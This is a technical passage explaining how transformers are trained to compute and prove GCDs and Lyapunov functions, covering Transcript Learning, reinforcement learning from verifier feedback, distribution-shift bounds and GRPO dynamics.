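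The models learned the late primes abruptly. One model in base 1000 made no visible progress for about 100 epochs of 300,000 pairs each, and then its accuracy on pairs with GCD 3 rose from 0.2% to 93% in five epochs.

Changing the training pairs helped much more. Among uniformly random numbers up to a million, 90% are above 100,000, so the training data almost never includes a pair like (6, 9). Charton switched to log-uniform sampling, which picks the logarithm of each number uniformly and makes one-digit numbers as common as six-digit ones. Both numbers are then below 100 in 11% of pairs. He compares these easy cases to the tables that children learn by heart. On uniformly random test pairs, the base-10 model trained this way reached 97.6% accuracy and predicted 48 GCDs correctly, compared with 84.7% and 13 for the model trained on the same distribution as the test.

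Charton then made large GCDs more common in training as well, giving each GCD k a probability proportional to 1/k instead of 1/k². Models with bases above 1000 now found 87 to 91 of the 100 GCDs, and the best missed only the nine primes above 53. But accuracy on random pairs fell slightly in base 10, to 94.3%. In base 2 it fell from 94.4% to 16.5%, because training included too few pairs with GCD 1 for the model to learn that answer.

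Making all 100 GCDs equally common in training was even worse. A base-10 model scored 81% after epoch 266 and 6% after epoch 267, though it found 14 GCDs both times. It still grouped pairs by the divisors it could detect and gave each group a single answer, but no GCD in a group was more common than the others, so that answer kept changing. Whenever the model gave the group containing GCD 1 an answer other than 1, it got at least 61% of random pairs wrong. After much longer training, a base-1000 model found 95 of the 100 GCDs, but it was right on only 43% of pairs with GCD 1, 74% with GCD 2 and 85% with GCD 3, which limits its accuracy on random pairs to about 60%.

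### Log-uniform pairs and base 210 in the proving experiments

Like Charton, Amit and colleagues draw each number log-uniformly and write it in base 210 when training their Self-Proving models. Their numbers run from 1 to 10,000, so each has at most two digits in that base. This range is smaller than Charton's, which let them train on a single GPU. They also test on log-uniform pairs, so their verifiability scores measure performance on a distribution where both numbers are below 100 in about a quarter of pairs. Under uniform sampling, that would be true of only about one pair in 10,000.

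Charton's explanation covers the GCD but not the Bézout coefficients, which cannot be read off the last digits. Amit and colleagues therefore tested whether the base matters for proofs too. They picked 68 bases between 2 and 1386, 17 each with one, two, three and four distinct prime factors, and trained one model per base on the same million or so examples. Average verifiability rose with the number of prime factors, and the error bars of the four groups did not overlap. The gain was only a few percentage points, and they attribute its small size to using about a tenth of the training data of their other runs.

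The size of the base may explain part of the gain, because numbers have fewer digits in a larger base. A base with four distinct prime factors must be at least 210, whereas a base with only one can be as small as 2.

### Obtaining inputs with proofs

Some training methods, including Transcript Learning, need inputs that come with accepted proofs. The forward way to get them is to sample an input from μ and run an honest prover on it. For the GCD, the prover is the extended Euclidean algorithm. If the prover is fast and succeeds on every input, the training inputs are distributed exactly according to μ.

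The backward method samples a proof first, then constructs an input that it proves. Amit and colleagues illustrate this with certified primes. Setting up a Diffie–Hellman key exchange, in which two parties agree on a secret over a public channel, requires a large prime p and the prime factors of p − 1. Starting from p would mean factoring p − 1, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that in general. The generator instead picks the factors, multiplies them, adds 1 and tests whether the result is prime. The factors 2, 3, 3 and 5 give 91 = 7·13, which it discards. The factors 2, 3, 5 and 7 give 211, which is prime, so it keeps the input 211 with the proof (2, 3, 5, 7). About one in 355 odd numbers of 1,024 bits is prime, so the generator may need several hundred attempts at that size, but each takes little computation.

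The distribution of the inputs now depends on how the generator picks proofs. If it uses only factors below 10, it will never produce the prime 227, because 226 = 2·113. A solver that only tries dividing by 2, 3, 5 and 7 could score perfectly on such data but would fail on 227. To avoid this bias, Amit and colleagues point to a 2003 algorithm by Adam Kalai that draws whole numbers uniformly along with their factors. Keeping only the numbers that are one less than a prime then gives every prime in the range the same chance.

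For most problems, nobody has such an algorithm. To generate satisfiable formulas, for example, a builder can pick an assignment at random and then pick, uniformly, a formula of fixed size that it satisfies. Any satisfiable formula of that size can come up, but its probability is proportional to the number of assignments that satisfy it. A formula with 1,000 satisfying assignments is therefore 1,000 times as likely to come up as one with a single satisfying assignment, which gives the solver only one solution to find.

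### The Lyapunov experiments

In *Global Lyapunov functions*, Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024) measured how much this bias matters on a problem with no known general method. A dynamical system gives the rate of change of some quantities as a function f of their current values. It is stable around a resting point if trajectories that start close enough to the point stay close to it. A Lyapunov function L certifies stability. If the resting point is at the origin, L is zero there and positive elsewhere, grows without limit far away, and never increases along a trajectory. The last condition is ∇L·f ≤ 0, where the gradient ∇L points in the direction in which L grows fastest.

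The backward procedure starts from L. Take L = x² + y², whose gradient is (2x, 2y). The downhill direction (−2x, −2y) satisfies the condition, but a model could recover L from it simply by integrating. The generator therefore adds a term at right angles to the gradient, such as x·(−y, x), and gets the system

dx/dt = −2x − xy, dy/dt = −2y + x².

The condition still holds because the added terms cancel: 2x(−2x − xy) + 2y(−2y + x²) = −4x² − 4y². The real procedure also multiplies the downhill components by random non-negative functions and simplifies the result to hide how it was built. Alfarano and colleagues did not scale the added vectors to unit length, because the length of the gradient would then appear in the equations and give a clue to L.

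In this way they made a million polynomial systems and a million non-polynomial ones. For comparison, they also worked forward from problem to solution, sampling random polynomial systems and keeping those for which an existing tool found a Lyapunov function that is a sum of squares. This method is slow, works only for systems of two or three equations, and has its own bias, towards systems the tool can solve. It produced 100,000 systems with Lyapunov functions and 300,000 with barrier functions, which meet a weaker condition because they may be zero away from the origin.

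Each trained model offered up to 50 candidates per system and succeeded if the verifier accepted at least one.

| Training data | Held-out data of the same kind | Forward, Lyapunov | Forward, barrier | Backward, polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backward, polynomial | 100% | 73% | 35% | (same kind) |
| Backward, non-polynomial | 87% | 75% | 24% | – |
| Forward, Lyapunov | 88% | (same kind) | 28% | 10% |
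| Forward, barrier | 98% | 93% | (same kind) | 15% |

The model trained on backward-made polynomial systems solved practically all new systems of that kind but only 73% of the forward-made ones. Alfarano and colleagues argue that it would have solved almost none of the forward-made systems if it had only learned to undo the generator. It scored just 35% on barrier functions, partly because the task is different. Even so, adding 300 forward-made barrier examples to the million training examples raised that score to 89%, and the score on forward-made Lyapunov systems from 73% to 83%.

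These figures may be slightly too low, because the verifier is incomplete in practice. With a ten-minute limit, the sum-of-squares check timed out on 10.4% of functions known to be correct. The verifier for non-polynomial systems is also weaker on soundness, because it combines a numerical search with a solver whose guarantee may cover only a ball around the origin.

The models were meant for systems that nobody had solved. Alfarano and colleagues sampled random systems, removed those that a simple test shows to be unstable, and ran models trained on a mixture of backward and forward examples. The models found Lyapunov functions for 11.8% of polynomial systems with two or three equations, 10.1% of those with two to five, and 12.7% of non-polynomial systems. Their sum-of-squares baseline solved 1.1% and 0.7% of the two polynomial sets. Nobody knows how many of the remaining systems are stable,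 or therefore how many solutions the models missed. Further training on 1,000 of the newly verified solutions raised a polynomial model's scores on the two polynomial sets from 11.7% to 13.5% and from 9.6% to 11.9%. Training on 5,000 brought no further gain and lowered the score on forward-made Lyapunov systems from 84% to 72%.

### What a generator leaves out

Amit and colleagues list this bias as a limitation of their approach, since a model may learn patterns of the construction instead of a general method. They recommend using diverse generators and testing on inputs from elsewhere. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2026) faced the same problem in *FISolver* with first integrals, which are quantities that stay constant along each trajectory. They construct equations from randomly chosen integrals, and warn that some structured families of equations may then be too rare in the training data.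 Like Alfarano and colleagues, they mix in a few forward-made examples.

Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster (2020) prove in *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach* that some bias is unavoidable for yes-or-no problems. Suppose a polynomial-time generator could produce every unsatisfiable formula, correctly labelled. The random bits it used for a formula would then be a short certificate that the formula is unsatisfiable, since anyone could rerun the generator on those bits and check that it outputs the formula. Under the standard assumption NP ≠ coNP, some unsatisfiable formulas have no such certificate, so every polynomial-time generator misses some of them, and the instances it does produce form an easier problem. A generator can still produce every satisfiable formula, as the one described above does, so if a solver only has to find satisfying assignments, its training data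 has skewed probabilities but no missing formulas.

Yehuda and colleagues also trained a network to decide whether the results of one database query always contain those of another. It was 94.2% accurate on half a million test pairs from the generator that produced its training data. It was less accurate on the full set of 537 million pairs of a certain small size, even though always answering "no" would have been correct for more than 90% of them. Its accuracy was lower still on a balanced set of larger queries.

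### How far verifiability can fall

Some limits on the damage follow from the definition. Let r(x) be the probability that V accepts the solver's answer and proof on input x. If the solver and V stay the same and only the distribution changes from μ to ν, verifiability falls by

Σ (μ(x) − ν(x))·r(x), summed over all inputs x.

Since r(x) lies between 0 and 1, the sum is largest when r(x) is 1 wherever μ(x) exceeds ν(x) and 0 everywhere else. This maximum is the total variation distance, ½ Σ |μ(x) − ν(x)|, so verifiability cannot fall by more than that. If 10% of the inputs in use are of a new kind and the rest still follow μ, the distance is at most 0.1, so a verifiability of 96% cannot fall below 86%.

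Another bound helps when failures are rare and no input becomes much more common. Suppose ν(x) ≤ κ·μ(x) for every x, so that no input becomes more than κ times likelier. The failure rate under ν is then

Σ ν(x)·(1 − r(x)) ≤ κ · Σ μ(x)·(1 − r(x)),

which is κ times the old failure rate. A failure rate of 4% becomes at most 20% for κ = 5. From κ = 25 the bound is 100% or more and guarantees nothing.

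The best GCD model of Amit and colleagues had a verifiability of 96% on log-uniform pairs. Switching to uniform pairs makes pairs of numbers near 10,000 about 85 times more likely, so the κ bound guarantees nothing. The total variation distance between the two distributions is about 0.82, which guarantees a verifiability of only 14%. The actual verifiability could be far higher, because both bounds allow for the worst case, in which the failures fall on inputs that the switch makes more likely. No finite κ exists if the new distribution includes inputs that never occur under μ, such as hundred-digit numbers. Neither bound helps much if an adversary picks the inputs.

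Soundness needs no such calculation, since s does not depend on μ.

### Checked solvers on unfamiliar inputs

Checking a Sudoku solver's answers guarantees soundness on every puzzle, but the solver may be correct much less often on puzzles harder than those it was trained on. A short program can check every row, column and box of a completed grid and compare the grid with the given digits. *Position* (Kong, Zhang and Liu, 2026) collects published results for neural solvers trained on puzzles with 31 to 42 given digits. One of them, SATNet, solved 98.3% of such puzzles but only 3.2% of puzzles with 17 to 34 given digits. A later solver, AKOrN, solved 89.5% of the harder puzzles by sampling 4,096 candidate grids for each and voting among them. The checker would reject every invalid grid from either solver, but a SATNet user would get an accepted answer to only about one in 31 of the harder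 puzzles.

In *SLyM*, Fu, Li and You (2026) retested the Lyapunov transformer of Alfarano and colleagues with a limit of 300 seconds per system. Their validation program accepted the transformer's candidates for 41 of 109 systems from the control literature (38%) and 141 of 600 generated systems (24%). The change of distribution is one possible cause of the failures. Another is that the transformer was trained to find functions valid everywhere, while the literature benchmark requires functions valid on stated regions. Acceptance is also weaker than proof, because the validation includes numerical screening. The program accepted candidates from Fu and colleagues' own method for 92 of the 109 literature systems and 326 of the 600 generated ones. In that method, a language model proposes only the terms of the function and an optimisation program sets the coefficients, so the model has less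 to predict correctly.

*Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) found that transformers that write programs did better on unfamiliar problems when their training data was broader. Models trained on a deliberately diverse set of programs solved about 19% of problems at the first attempt on each of three test distributions, two of which were unfamiliar. With narrower training data, the rate dropped to about 10% on unfamiliar distributions.

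## Training on proofs the verifier has accepted

Transcript Learning trains a solver on inputs paired with accepted proofs. Amit and colleagues designed it for problems where an honest prover is fast enough to run many times. Given an input x, the solver learns to produce the rest of an accepted transcript, much as a language model learns to continue a text.

Zhao and Kang (2026) argue in *Lecture 13*, their notes on Paradise's MIT lecture, that training a model to imitate a fast honest prover can be useful because the model can take less computation to run. An honest prover must handle every input, including the hardest, while the model only has to handle typical inputs from μ. The builder only has to collect transcripts and train on them once, and can then discard the honest prover.

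This answer does not apply to the GCD. Euclid's algorithm needs only a few divisions, while Amit and colleagues' transformer, with 6.3 million parameters, does roughly 12 million arithmetic operations for each symbol it outputs. Their experiment tests whether a model can learn to prove its answers, but it does not save computation.

### From a transcript to an update

Transformers read and write text in units called tokens. In the GCD experiment, a token is a plus or minus sign, a digit in base 210, or a marker that ends a number and identifies it. For 212 and 159, the honest prover sends the answer 53 and the certificate (1, −1). Each of these three numbers is written as a sign, one digit and a marker, so the prover's part of the transcript has nine tokens.

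One round of training has four steps.

1. Draw an input x from μ, let the honest prover convince V, and record the transcript.
2. For each token the prover sent, show the model everything that comes before it in the transcript, and compute the probability α that the model outputs this token next.
3. For each of these tokens, compute the gradient ∇log α, the direction in which a change of the parameters raises log α fastest.
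4. Add up the gradients, multiply the sum by the product of all the α, and move the parameters a small distance in that direction.

If the prover sent m tokens and θ is the list of the model's parameters, the fourth step is

θ ← θ + λ · (α₁·α₂·…·α_m) · (∇log α₁ + ∇log α₂ + … + ∇log α_m),

where the learning rate λ sets the size of the step.

The model also reads V's questions in the transcript, but it doesn't learn to produce them, because V supplies them when the solver is in use. In the protocol for graph non-isomorphism, for example, the model learns to output the answer and the guesses but not the shuffled graphs.

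Suppose a half-trained model gives probability 0.9 to the digit 53, 0.8 to the digit 1 of the first coefficient, 0.5 to the minus sign, and nearly 1 to the other six tokens. It reproduces the whole answer and proof with probability 0.9 · 0.8 · 0.5 = 0.36. A transformer computes a score for every possible token and converts the scores into probabilities. If a token has probability α, the gradient of log α with respect to that token's score is 1 − α. The update therefore raises the scores of the minus sign and the digit 53 in proportion to 0.5 and 0.1, respectively, after multiplying both by 0.36.

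### Agreement

The quantity that these updates increase is the agreement A(θ). It is the probability that a model with parameters θ reproduces the honest prover's tokens exactly, when x comes from μ and V sends the model the same questions as it sent the honest prover. In terms of the token probabilities,

A(θ) = E[α₁·α₂·…·α_m],

where E is the average over inputs and transcripts.

V accepts every honest transcript. Whenever the model reproduces one, V accepts the model's answer and proof too, so

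A(θ) ≤ ver(θ),

where ver(θ) is the verifiability of the model with parameters θ. This holds for any model. Agreement is useful for training because the builder can compute the α directly, without waiting for the model to stumble on an accepted proof.

It can be far too pessimistic, though. For 212 and 159, the certificate (4, −5) is as good as (1, −1), since 4·212 − 5·159 = 53, and every pair of numbers has infinitely many valid certificates. A model that always sent a valid certificate other than the honest prover's would have verifiability 1 and agreement 0. The honest prover also should not choose among proofs at random. If it picks one of two certificates by a coin flip, no model's agreement can exceed 1/2. The extended Euclidean algorithm avoids this because it always returns the same coefficients for the same pair.

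The update rule follows from the definition. For any positive quantity P, ∇P = P·∇log P. If P is the product α₁·…·α_m, its logarithm is the sum of the log α, and therefore

∇A(θ) = E[(α₁·…·α_m) · (∇log α₁ + … + ∇log α_m)].

The expression inside the average is the direction of the update in step 4. Each transcript gives a noisy estimate of ∇A, and the estimates are right on average. (Zhao and Kang's pseudocode leaves out the logarithm in step 3, and the identity fails without it.)

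### The convergence theorem

Amit and colleagues prove that Transcript Learning reaches a chosen verifiability under four conditions:

- The prover sends at most C tokens in any interaction.
- The gradient ∇log α of any token, after any text, has length at most B_Lip.
- Some parameter setting θ*, of length less than B_Norm, has agreement at least 1 − ε/2.
- A is concave, so that between any two parameter settings it never dips below the straight line joining its values there.

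If the learner starts with all parameters at zero and uses

N ≥ 4·C²·B_Norm²·B_Lip² / ε²

transcripts, with learning rate λ = B_Norm/(C·B_Lip·√N), then the average of all the parameter settings it passes through has expected verifiability at least 1 − ε.

The proof treats the procedure as stochastic gradient ascent, which increases a function by following noisy estimates of its gradient. Each estimate has length at most C·B_Lip, because it is a sum of at most C gradients multiplied by a probability. By a textbook result, the expected agreement of the averaged parameters is at most B_Norm·C·B_Lip/√N below that of θ*. With N as above, this gap is at most ε/2. The agreement of θ* is within ε/2 of 1, so the expected agreement is at least 1 − ε, and verifiability is at least as high.

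Suppose, for simplicity, that B_Norm·B_Lip = 1. For ε = 10%, a proof of 10 tokens then needs N = 40,000 transcripts, and a proof of 20 tokens needs four times as many, or 160,000. Cutting ε from 10% to 1% multiplies N by 100, so the 10-token proof needs 4 million. Other things being equal, a builder should prefer a proof system with shorter messages.

The theorem bounds the expected failure rate, which is the average over possible training runs, although the statement on Paradise's slides omits the word "expected". A single run can do worse. If the expected failure rate is at most 1%, the chance that a given run ends with a failure rate of 10% or more is at most one in ten.

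### What is left of the theorem for neural networks

Concavity is the condition that fails. A(θ) is a probability, so it is never negative. Suppose it is concave on the whole parameter space and not constant. Then it falls somewhere along some line. The slope of a concave function never increases, so A would keep falling at least as fast from there and eventually drop below zero. A concave A must therefore be constant, in which case training could not improve on the untrained model.

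The condition may hold only on a bounded region, such as the ball of parameter settings with norm at most B_Norm. The learner must then keep the parameters inside that region, which it can do by moving them to the nearest point of the ball whenever a step takes them outside. The textbook bound still holds with this correction.

Even on a bounded region, simple models can violate the condition. For example, if a lookup table stores the probabilities a and b of the only two tokens in a proof, then A = ab. As a and b rise together from 0 to 1, A is 0 at the start, 1/4 halfway and 1 at the end, but a concave function with the same endpoints would be at least 1/2 halfway.

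For neural networks, there is a more general objection to assuming that A is concave on the ball. Swapping two hidden units in the same layer, along with their connections, changes θ but not its length or what the network computes. If A were concave, the network halfway between the two settings would have at least the same agreement, and in that network the two units are identical. Averaging over all orderings of a layer's units makes them all identical. Concavity would therefore imply that some network whose layers each contain copies of a single unit does at least as well as the best network in the ball, which nobody expects of a transformer that computes anything interesting.

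The formula for N also conceals how much depends on the starting model. Let A₀ be its agreement. The gradient of A at the start has length at most A₀·C·B_Lip, because the product of the α averages A₀ there. A concave function never rises above its tangent, so within a distance B_Norm of the start the agreement is at most

A₀ + A₀·C·B_Lip·B_Norm.

θ* can reach 1 − ε/2 only if C·B_Norm·B_Lip is at least (1 − ε/2)/A₀ − 1. A typical network with all its parameters set to zero gives every token the same probability. The GCD experiment has more than 210 possible tokens, and the network must get at least nine right, so A₀ is below 10⁻²⁰. For ε = 10%, the theorem would then require more than 10⁴⁴ transcripts. Doubling a proof's length therefore quadruples the number of transcripts required only if the other constants stay fixed, which they cannot do for a learner that starts from uniform guessing,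 because A₀ shrinks exponentially with the number of tokens it must get right.

The number of transcripts needed is less prohibitive for a model that already reproduces some of them. If A₀ is 1% and the ball is centred on that model's parameters, the same calculation gives a minimum of about 3.5 million transcripts for ε = 10%. The theorem may therefore come closer to describing fine-tuning a capable model than training from scratch, although the objection about swapped units also applies to fine-tuning once the ball is large enough to contain the swapped networks.

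Paradise's slides label the last three conditions "necessary", in quotation marks, for reasoning about the convergence of neural networks. Even without concavity, agreement is a lower bound on verifiability for every model, and the gradient formula holds for every model whose probabilities are differentiable. But for a transformer there is no guarantee that following the gradient leads to high agreement, so the builder has to measure verifiability after training.

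Developers who train language models on text usually leave out the product of the α in step 4. They add up the gradients of log α alone, which amounts to minimising

L = −E[log α₁ + … + log α_m],

the cross-entropy loss of a whole transcript. Amit and colleagues built their GCD models on nanoGPT, a public implementation whose standard loss is the per-token average of this quantity. Without some such change, an untrained model would hardly move, because the product would multiply every update by less than 10⁻²⁰.

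The loss still gives a guarantee about proofs. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so A(θ) ≥ e^(−L). A loss of 0.1 per transcript, measured on new inputs from μ, therefore implies an agreement of at least 90%, and verifiability is at least as high as agreement. The lookup table with two tokens is also better behaved under this objective, because log a + log b is concave. A transformer's loss has no such simple shape, so whether training succeeds has to be determined by experiment.

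### The GCD experiment

Amit and colleagues trained transformers with 8 layers, 8 attention heads and 6.3 million parameters from scratch on log-uniform pairs in base 210. Training ran for 100,000 updates on batches of 1,024 examples. One version of the paper gives the dataset size as 1,024,000 examples, but an appendix gives about 10 million. The larger figure fits better with their remark that the runs comparing bases, which had about a million examples, used a tenth of the usual data. If it is correct, the model saw each example about ten times.

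The baseline model learned only to output the GCD. A second model learned from transcripts that included the certificate, and a third from transcripts that also included intermediate steps of the calculation. Each model was then tested on 1,000 pairs held out from training. For each pair, the model could output an answer and a certificate, and the verifier checked its output.

| Training | Correctness | Verifiability |
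|---|---|---|
| GCD only | 99.8% | none |
| Transcript Learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript Learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The baseline model has no verifiability score because it outputs no certificates. The second model, which learned to prove its answers, was correct about one percentage point less often, with 12 wrong answers in 1,000 compared with the baseline's 2. Much more often, on 38.5% of the pairs, it gave a correct answer with a certificate that the verifier rejected. Adding intermediate steps reduced that share to 2.6%. Paradise's slides give the third model's verifiability as 96.7%, a difference of seven pairs, which is about the size of the sampling error on a test of 1,000.

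These results are for small models on a single problem with a one-message proof, and they provide little evidence about how Transcript Learning would work for a protocol with many rounds. However, they are easy to check because the longer Transcript Learning runs took about 75 minutes each on one GPU, and the trained models are public as *Self-Proving GPT Models for GCD* (2024).

### Annotated transcripts

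Amit and colleagues call the intermediate steps annotations. Their example is the pair (46, 39), whose GCD is 1. This is Paradise's pair (92, 78) divided by two, so the coefficients are again −11 and 13. The extended Euclidean algorithm tracks a remainder r and a coefficient s, where r equals 46s plus a multiple of 39. At each step it also computes q, the quotient of the current remainder and the next.

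| Step | r | s | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 39 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | −5 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| result | 1 | −11 | |

Each new r or s is the value two rows up minus q times the value one row up, where q is also from two rows up. In the fourth row, r is 39 − 5·7 = 4 and s is 0 − 5·1 = −5. When the remainder r reaches 1, s is −11, and the other coefficient is (1 + 11·46)/39 = 13.

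An annotated transcript contains the answer 1, the values in the first T rows, and then the coefficients −11 and 13. The cutoff T keeps the transcript from growing too long. With T = 3, the model writes out the rows that start with 46, 39 and 7, and must then produce −11 and 13 without writing any more intermediate rows. For pairs that take fewer than T steps, the final coefficients fill the remaining places.

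After the model finishes, a simple program removes the annotation and passes only the answer and the coefficients to the verifier. A wrong intermediate step therefore doesn't matter if the coefficients are right, and the soundness proof is unchanged.

The steps help because a transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token. Without annotation, the model must carry out most of Euclid's algorithm inside its eight layers before writing the first digit of the certificate. Annotation lets it write down a quotient and a remainder, read them back, and do one small piece of arithmetic at a time. Amit and colleagues compare this to chain-of-thought, in which language models write out their reasoning.

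Chain-of-thought usually puts the reasoning before the answer. Here the model outputs the GCD before the steps, so the steps can help it with the certificate but not with the answer. This fits the results: correctness stayed about the same (98.8% and 98.6%) while verifiability rose by more than 35 points. For a certificate like this one, putting the answer last would leave the verifier just as sound and might also help the model get more answers right. In an interactive proof, however, the answer has to come before V's questions about it.

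The annotated models learned much better from the same number of examples, even though annotation raises the convergence theorem's N if C is the only constant that changes. Each annotated step consists of three numbers, which take about as many tokens as the answer and certificate together, so five steps make the transcript about six times as long and multiply N by 36. The results are consistent with the theorem because N is a sufficient number of transcripts, and a model may need fewer. A network that computes one step at a time may also need smaller parameters than one that computes everything at once, which would lower B_Norm.

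Annotation took almost no extra work in this case, since the honest prover computes all these values anyway and only has to save them. It is harder to obtain when a builder generates data backwards, starting with the proof, because there is no derivation to record.

### The Euclidean-depth test

A model trained with T = 3 might learn only to carry out the three steps it has seen. To rule this out, Amit and colleagues define the Euclidean depth of a pair as the number of steps Euclid's algorithm takes on it, so (46, 39) has depth 5. A model that could only carry out the steps in its annotation would fail on every pair deeper than T, so its verifiability could not exceed the share of pairs with depth at most T.

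They estimated these shares from 100,000 random pairs. About 47% have depth at most 3, 63% at most 4 and 75% at most 5. They trained three models at each cutoff, differing only in their random seeds. Average verifiability rose with T and exceeded the corresponding share at every cutoff. So at least some of the accepted certificates must have come from pairs where the annotation stopped before the algorithm did.

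The unannotated model is further evidence of this, since it proved 60.3% of its answers with no steps written out. But a model could exceed the share without a general method, by working out one or two further steps inside its layers and failing on everything deeper. Reporting verifiability separately for each depth would show whether this is happening. Pairs below 10,000 can have depths of up to 19, as (4181, 6765) does, but such deep pairs are so rare under μ that a model could fail on all of them and still score 96%.

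## Training on the verifier's verdicts

Transcript Learning trains the solver to copy accepted proofs, so it needs a supply of them. Reinforcement learning from verifier feedback (RLVF), the second method of Amit and colleagues, needs only inputs and the verifier V. The solver attempts an answer and a proof, V accepts or rejects the attempt, and the builder adjusts the solver's parameters to make accepted attempts more likely.

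### From a verdict to an update

One round of training has four steps.

1. Draw an input x from μ, and let the solver output an answer, picking each token at random according to its own probabilities.
2. Run the proof. V sends its questions, the solver replies in the same random way, and V accepts or rejects.
3. If V rejects, leave the parameters alone.
4. If V accepts, compute ∇log α for every token the solver sent, add up these gradients, and move the parameters a small distance in that direction.

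With Acc equal to 1 if V accepts and 0 if it rejects, the update is

θ ← θ + λ · Acc · (∇log α₁ + … + ∇log α_m).

The verifier V can be any program, since training doesn't require differentiating it. The builder also saves computation by not computing gradients for rejected attempts, which would take more computation than generating the text.

This update follows the gradient of verifiability itself. Fix an input x and let P(π) be the probability that the solver and V produce the transcript π. The chance of acceptance on x is the sum of P(π) over all transcripts that V accepts. Since ∇P = P·∇log P, the gradient of this sum is the sum of P(π)·∇log P(π) over the same transcripts. The logarithm of P(π) is the sum of the log α, plus the logarithms of the probabilities of V's questions. Given the transcript so far, V's questions don't depend on θ, so their part of the gradient is zero. Averaging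 over x gives

∇ver(θ) = E[Acc · (∇log α₁ + … + ∇log α_m)],

and the expression inside the average is the direction of the update.

Transcript Learning multiplies its update by the product of all the α. RLVF doesn't need this factor, because the solver already produces each transcript with the right probability. RLVF also reinforces every valid proof the solver produces, whereas Transcript Learning reinforces only the honest prover's. For example, if the solver sometimes proves GCD(212, 159) = 53 with (1, −1) and sometimes with (4, −5), RLVF reinforces both certificates.

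As with Transcript Learning, following the gradient doesn't guarantee that a neural network will end up with high verifiability. Amit and colleagues don't prove a convergence theorem for RLVF and leave the question to future work.

### Why the solver must already succeed sometimes

If V accepts one attempt in 10,000, a batch of 2,048 attempts contains 0.2 accepted attempts on average. The chance that it contains none is 0.9999²⁰⁴⁸, or about 81%, so about four batches in five leave the solver unchanged. At a success rate of 48%, the same batch contains about 980 accepted attempts.

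Larger batches solve only part of the problem, because the gradient is tiny when success is rare. Its length is at most ver(θ)·C·B_Lip, by the same argument as for agreement. V also gives only a single verdict at the end, so a proof with one wrong digit gets the same feedback as gibberish. Amit and colleagues therefore start from a solver that Transcript Learning has already brought to moderate verifiability.

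### The GCD run

In the main results of Amit and colleagues, RLVF raised the verifiability of a GCD solver from 60.3% to 78.3%, while correctness barely changed, from 98.8% to 98.9%. The gain came from pairs for which the solver had already given the right GCD but with an invalid certificate. The share of such pairs fell from 38.5% to 20.6%.

The size of the improvement is uncertain because the paper gives three different starting values. For example, the text describes a rise from 40% to 79.3%, but the caption of the learning curve puts the start at 48%. Amit and colleagues report only one RLVF run, so these values cannot come from separate experiments with different starting models. The gain was between 18 and 39 percentage points, and one run doesn't show how much it would vary with another random seed.

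The run took about four million iterations, or one month and four days on one GPU. That is roughly 650 times as long as a 75-minute run of Transcript Learning, which reached 96.0% verifiability with annotated transcripts. If every iteration used the stated batch of 2,048 pairs, the solver made about 8 billion attempts on a problem with only 100 million possible inputs.

RLVF is a poor choice for the GCD because Euclid's algorithm can generate as many annotated proofs as needed. The method is meant for problems where the builder can check proofs but has too few examples to train a model by imitation.

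### Verifiable rewards for language models

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a close relative of RLVF, is now widely used. A language model attempts problems that a program can mark, and training reinforces the attempts that pass. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, call RLVR a standard paradigm for training language models after their initial training on text. Amit and colleagues write that others implemented and widely adopted RLVF after their May 2024 preprint, and they describe RLVR as RLVF with an added penalty for drifting from the starting model. They acknowledge that RLVF is an instance of the policy gradient method, which dates from 1999. Their contribution is to apply the method to interactive proofs and connect it with verifiability.

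In RLVR, the checking program often compares the model's answer with a stored one or runs a set of tests. A stored answer can't be used to check the answer to a new question, but the verifier in RLVF can check the solver's answer to any input, so it remains useful after training.

Most RLVR systems use a refinement called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which also learns from failures. For any fixed input, the average of ∇log P over all the solver's attempts is zero, because the probabilities always add to 1. The builder can therefore subtract a constant from every reward without changing the average update. GRPO samples a group of attempts at the same input, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If V accepts two of eight attempts, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each accepted attempt gets a weight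 of +1.73 and each rejected one gets −0.58, so training pushes the solver away from the rejected attempts.

Because of the division, GRPO no longer follows the gradient of verifiability exactly. It gives an input with a 1% success rate about five times the weight of one with a 50% success rate.

### What the starting solver and the choice of inputs allow

If V accepts all the attempts in a group, or none of them, every weight is zero and the group teaches the solver nothing. With a success rate of a and groups of K attempts, the chance of a useful group is

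1 − aᴷ − (1 − a)ᴷ.

Useful groups also differ in how much they change the solver. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analyse GRPO on a single input with an error-free verifier, assuming small steps and large groups. They find that the success rate a improves at a speed proportional to (a(1 − a))^(3/2), which is greatest at a = 1/2.

| Success rate on the input | Chance that 8 attempts give a signal | Speed, relative to a success rate of 50% |
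|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 1 |
| 10% or 90% | 57% | 0.22 |
| 1% or 99% | 7.7% | 0.008 |
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 0.000008 |

The builder must therefore choose training inputs to suit the current solver. If the solver almost always solves some problems in a set and almost never solves the others, it may learn very little from them, even if its average success rate is 50%. As training goes on, inputs that were once useful become too easy.

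When the success rate is exactly zero, the formula gives a speed of zero forever. Rad and colleagues conclude that RLVR can strengthen solutions the starting model already finds, but cannot reliably add new ones. Their model supports this only for a single input considered alone. A language model shares its parameters across inputs, so training on easier problems might raise its success rate on a harder one above zero. The analysis does not include this effect.

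The experimental evidence is divided on whether this training extends what a model can solve. Plyusov and colleagues cite studies that measure pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. The trained models did better than their starting models with a single attempt, but could do worse with enough attempts. This suggests that training concentrated probability on solutions the starting models could already find. Plyusov and colleagues also cite studies in which longer or more carefully scaled training did extend what a model can solve, and they call the question open.

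### Losing rare correct solutions

Part of the decline at large k has a simple statistical cause. Suppose a solver answers an input correctly with probability μ₊, and within that a particular rare type of correct solution has probability τ. Training can miss this type while still changing the solver, if a group contains both accepted and rejected attempts but no example of it. Plyusov and colleagues show that for a group of N attempts this happens with probability

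(1 − τ)ᴺ − (μ₊ − τ)ᴺ − (1 − μ₊)ᴺ.

The first term is the chance that the rare type doesn't appear. The other two remove the groups that give no signal because their attempts are all correct or all wrong.

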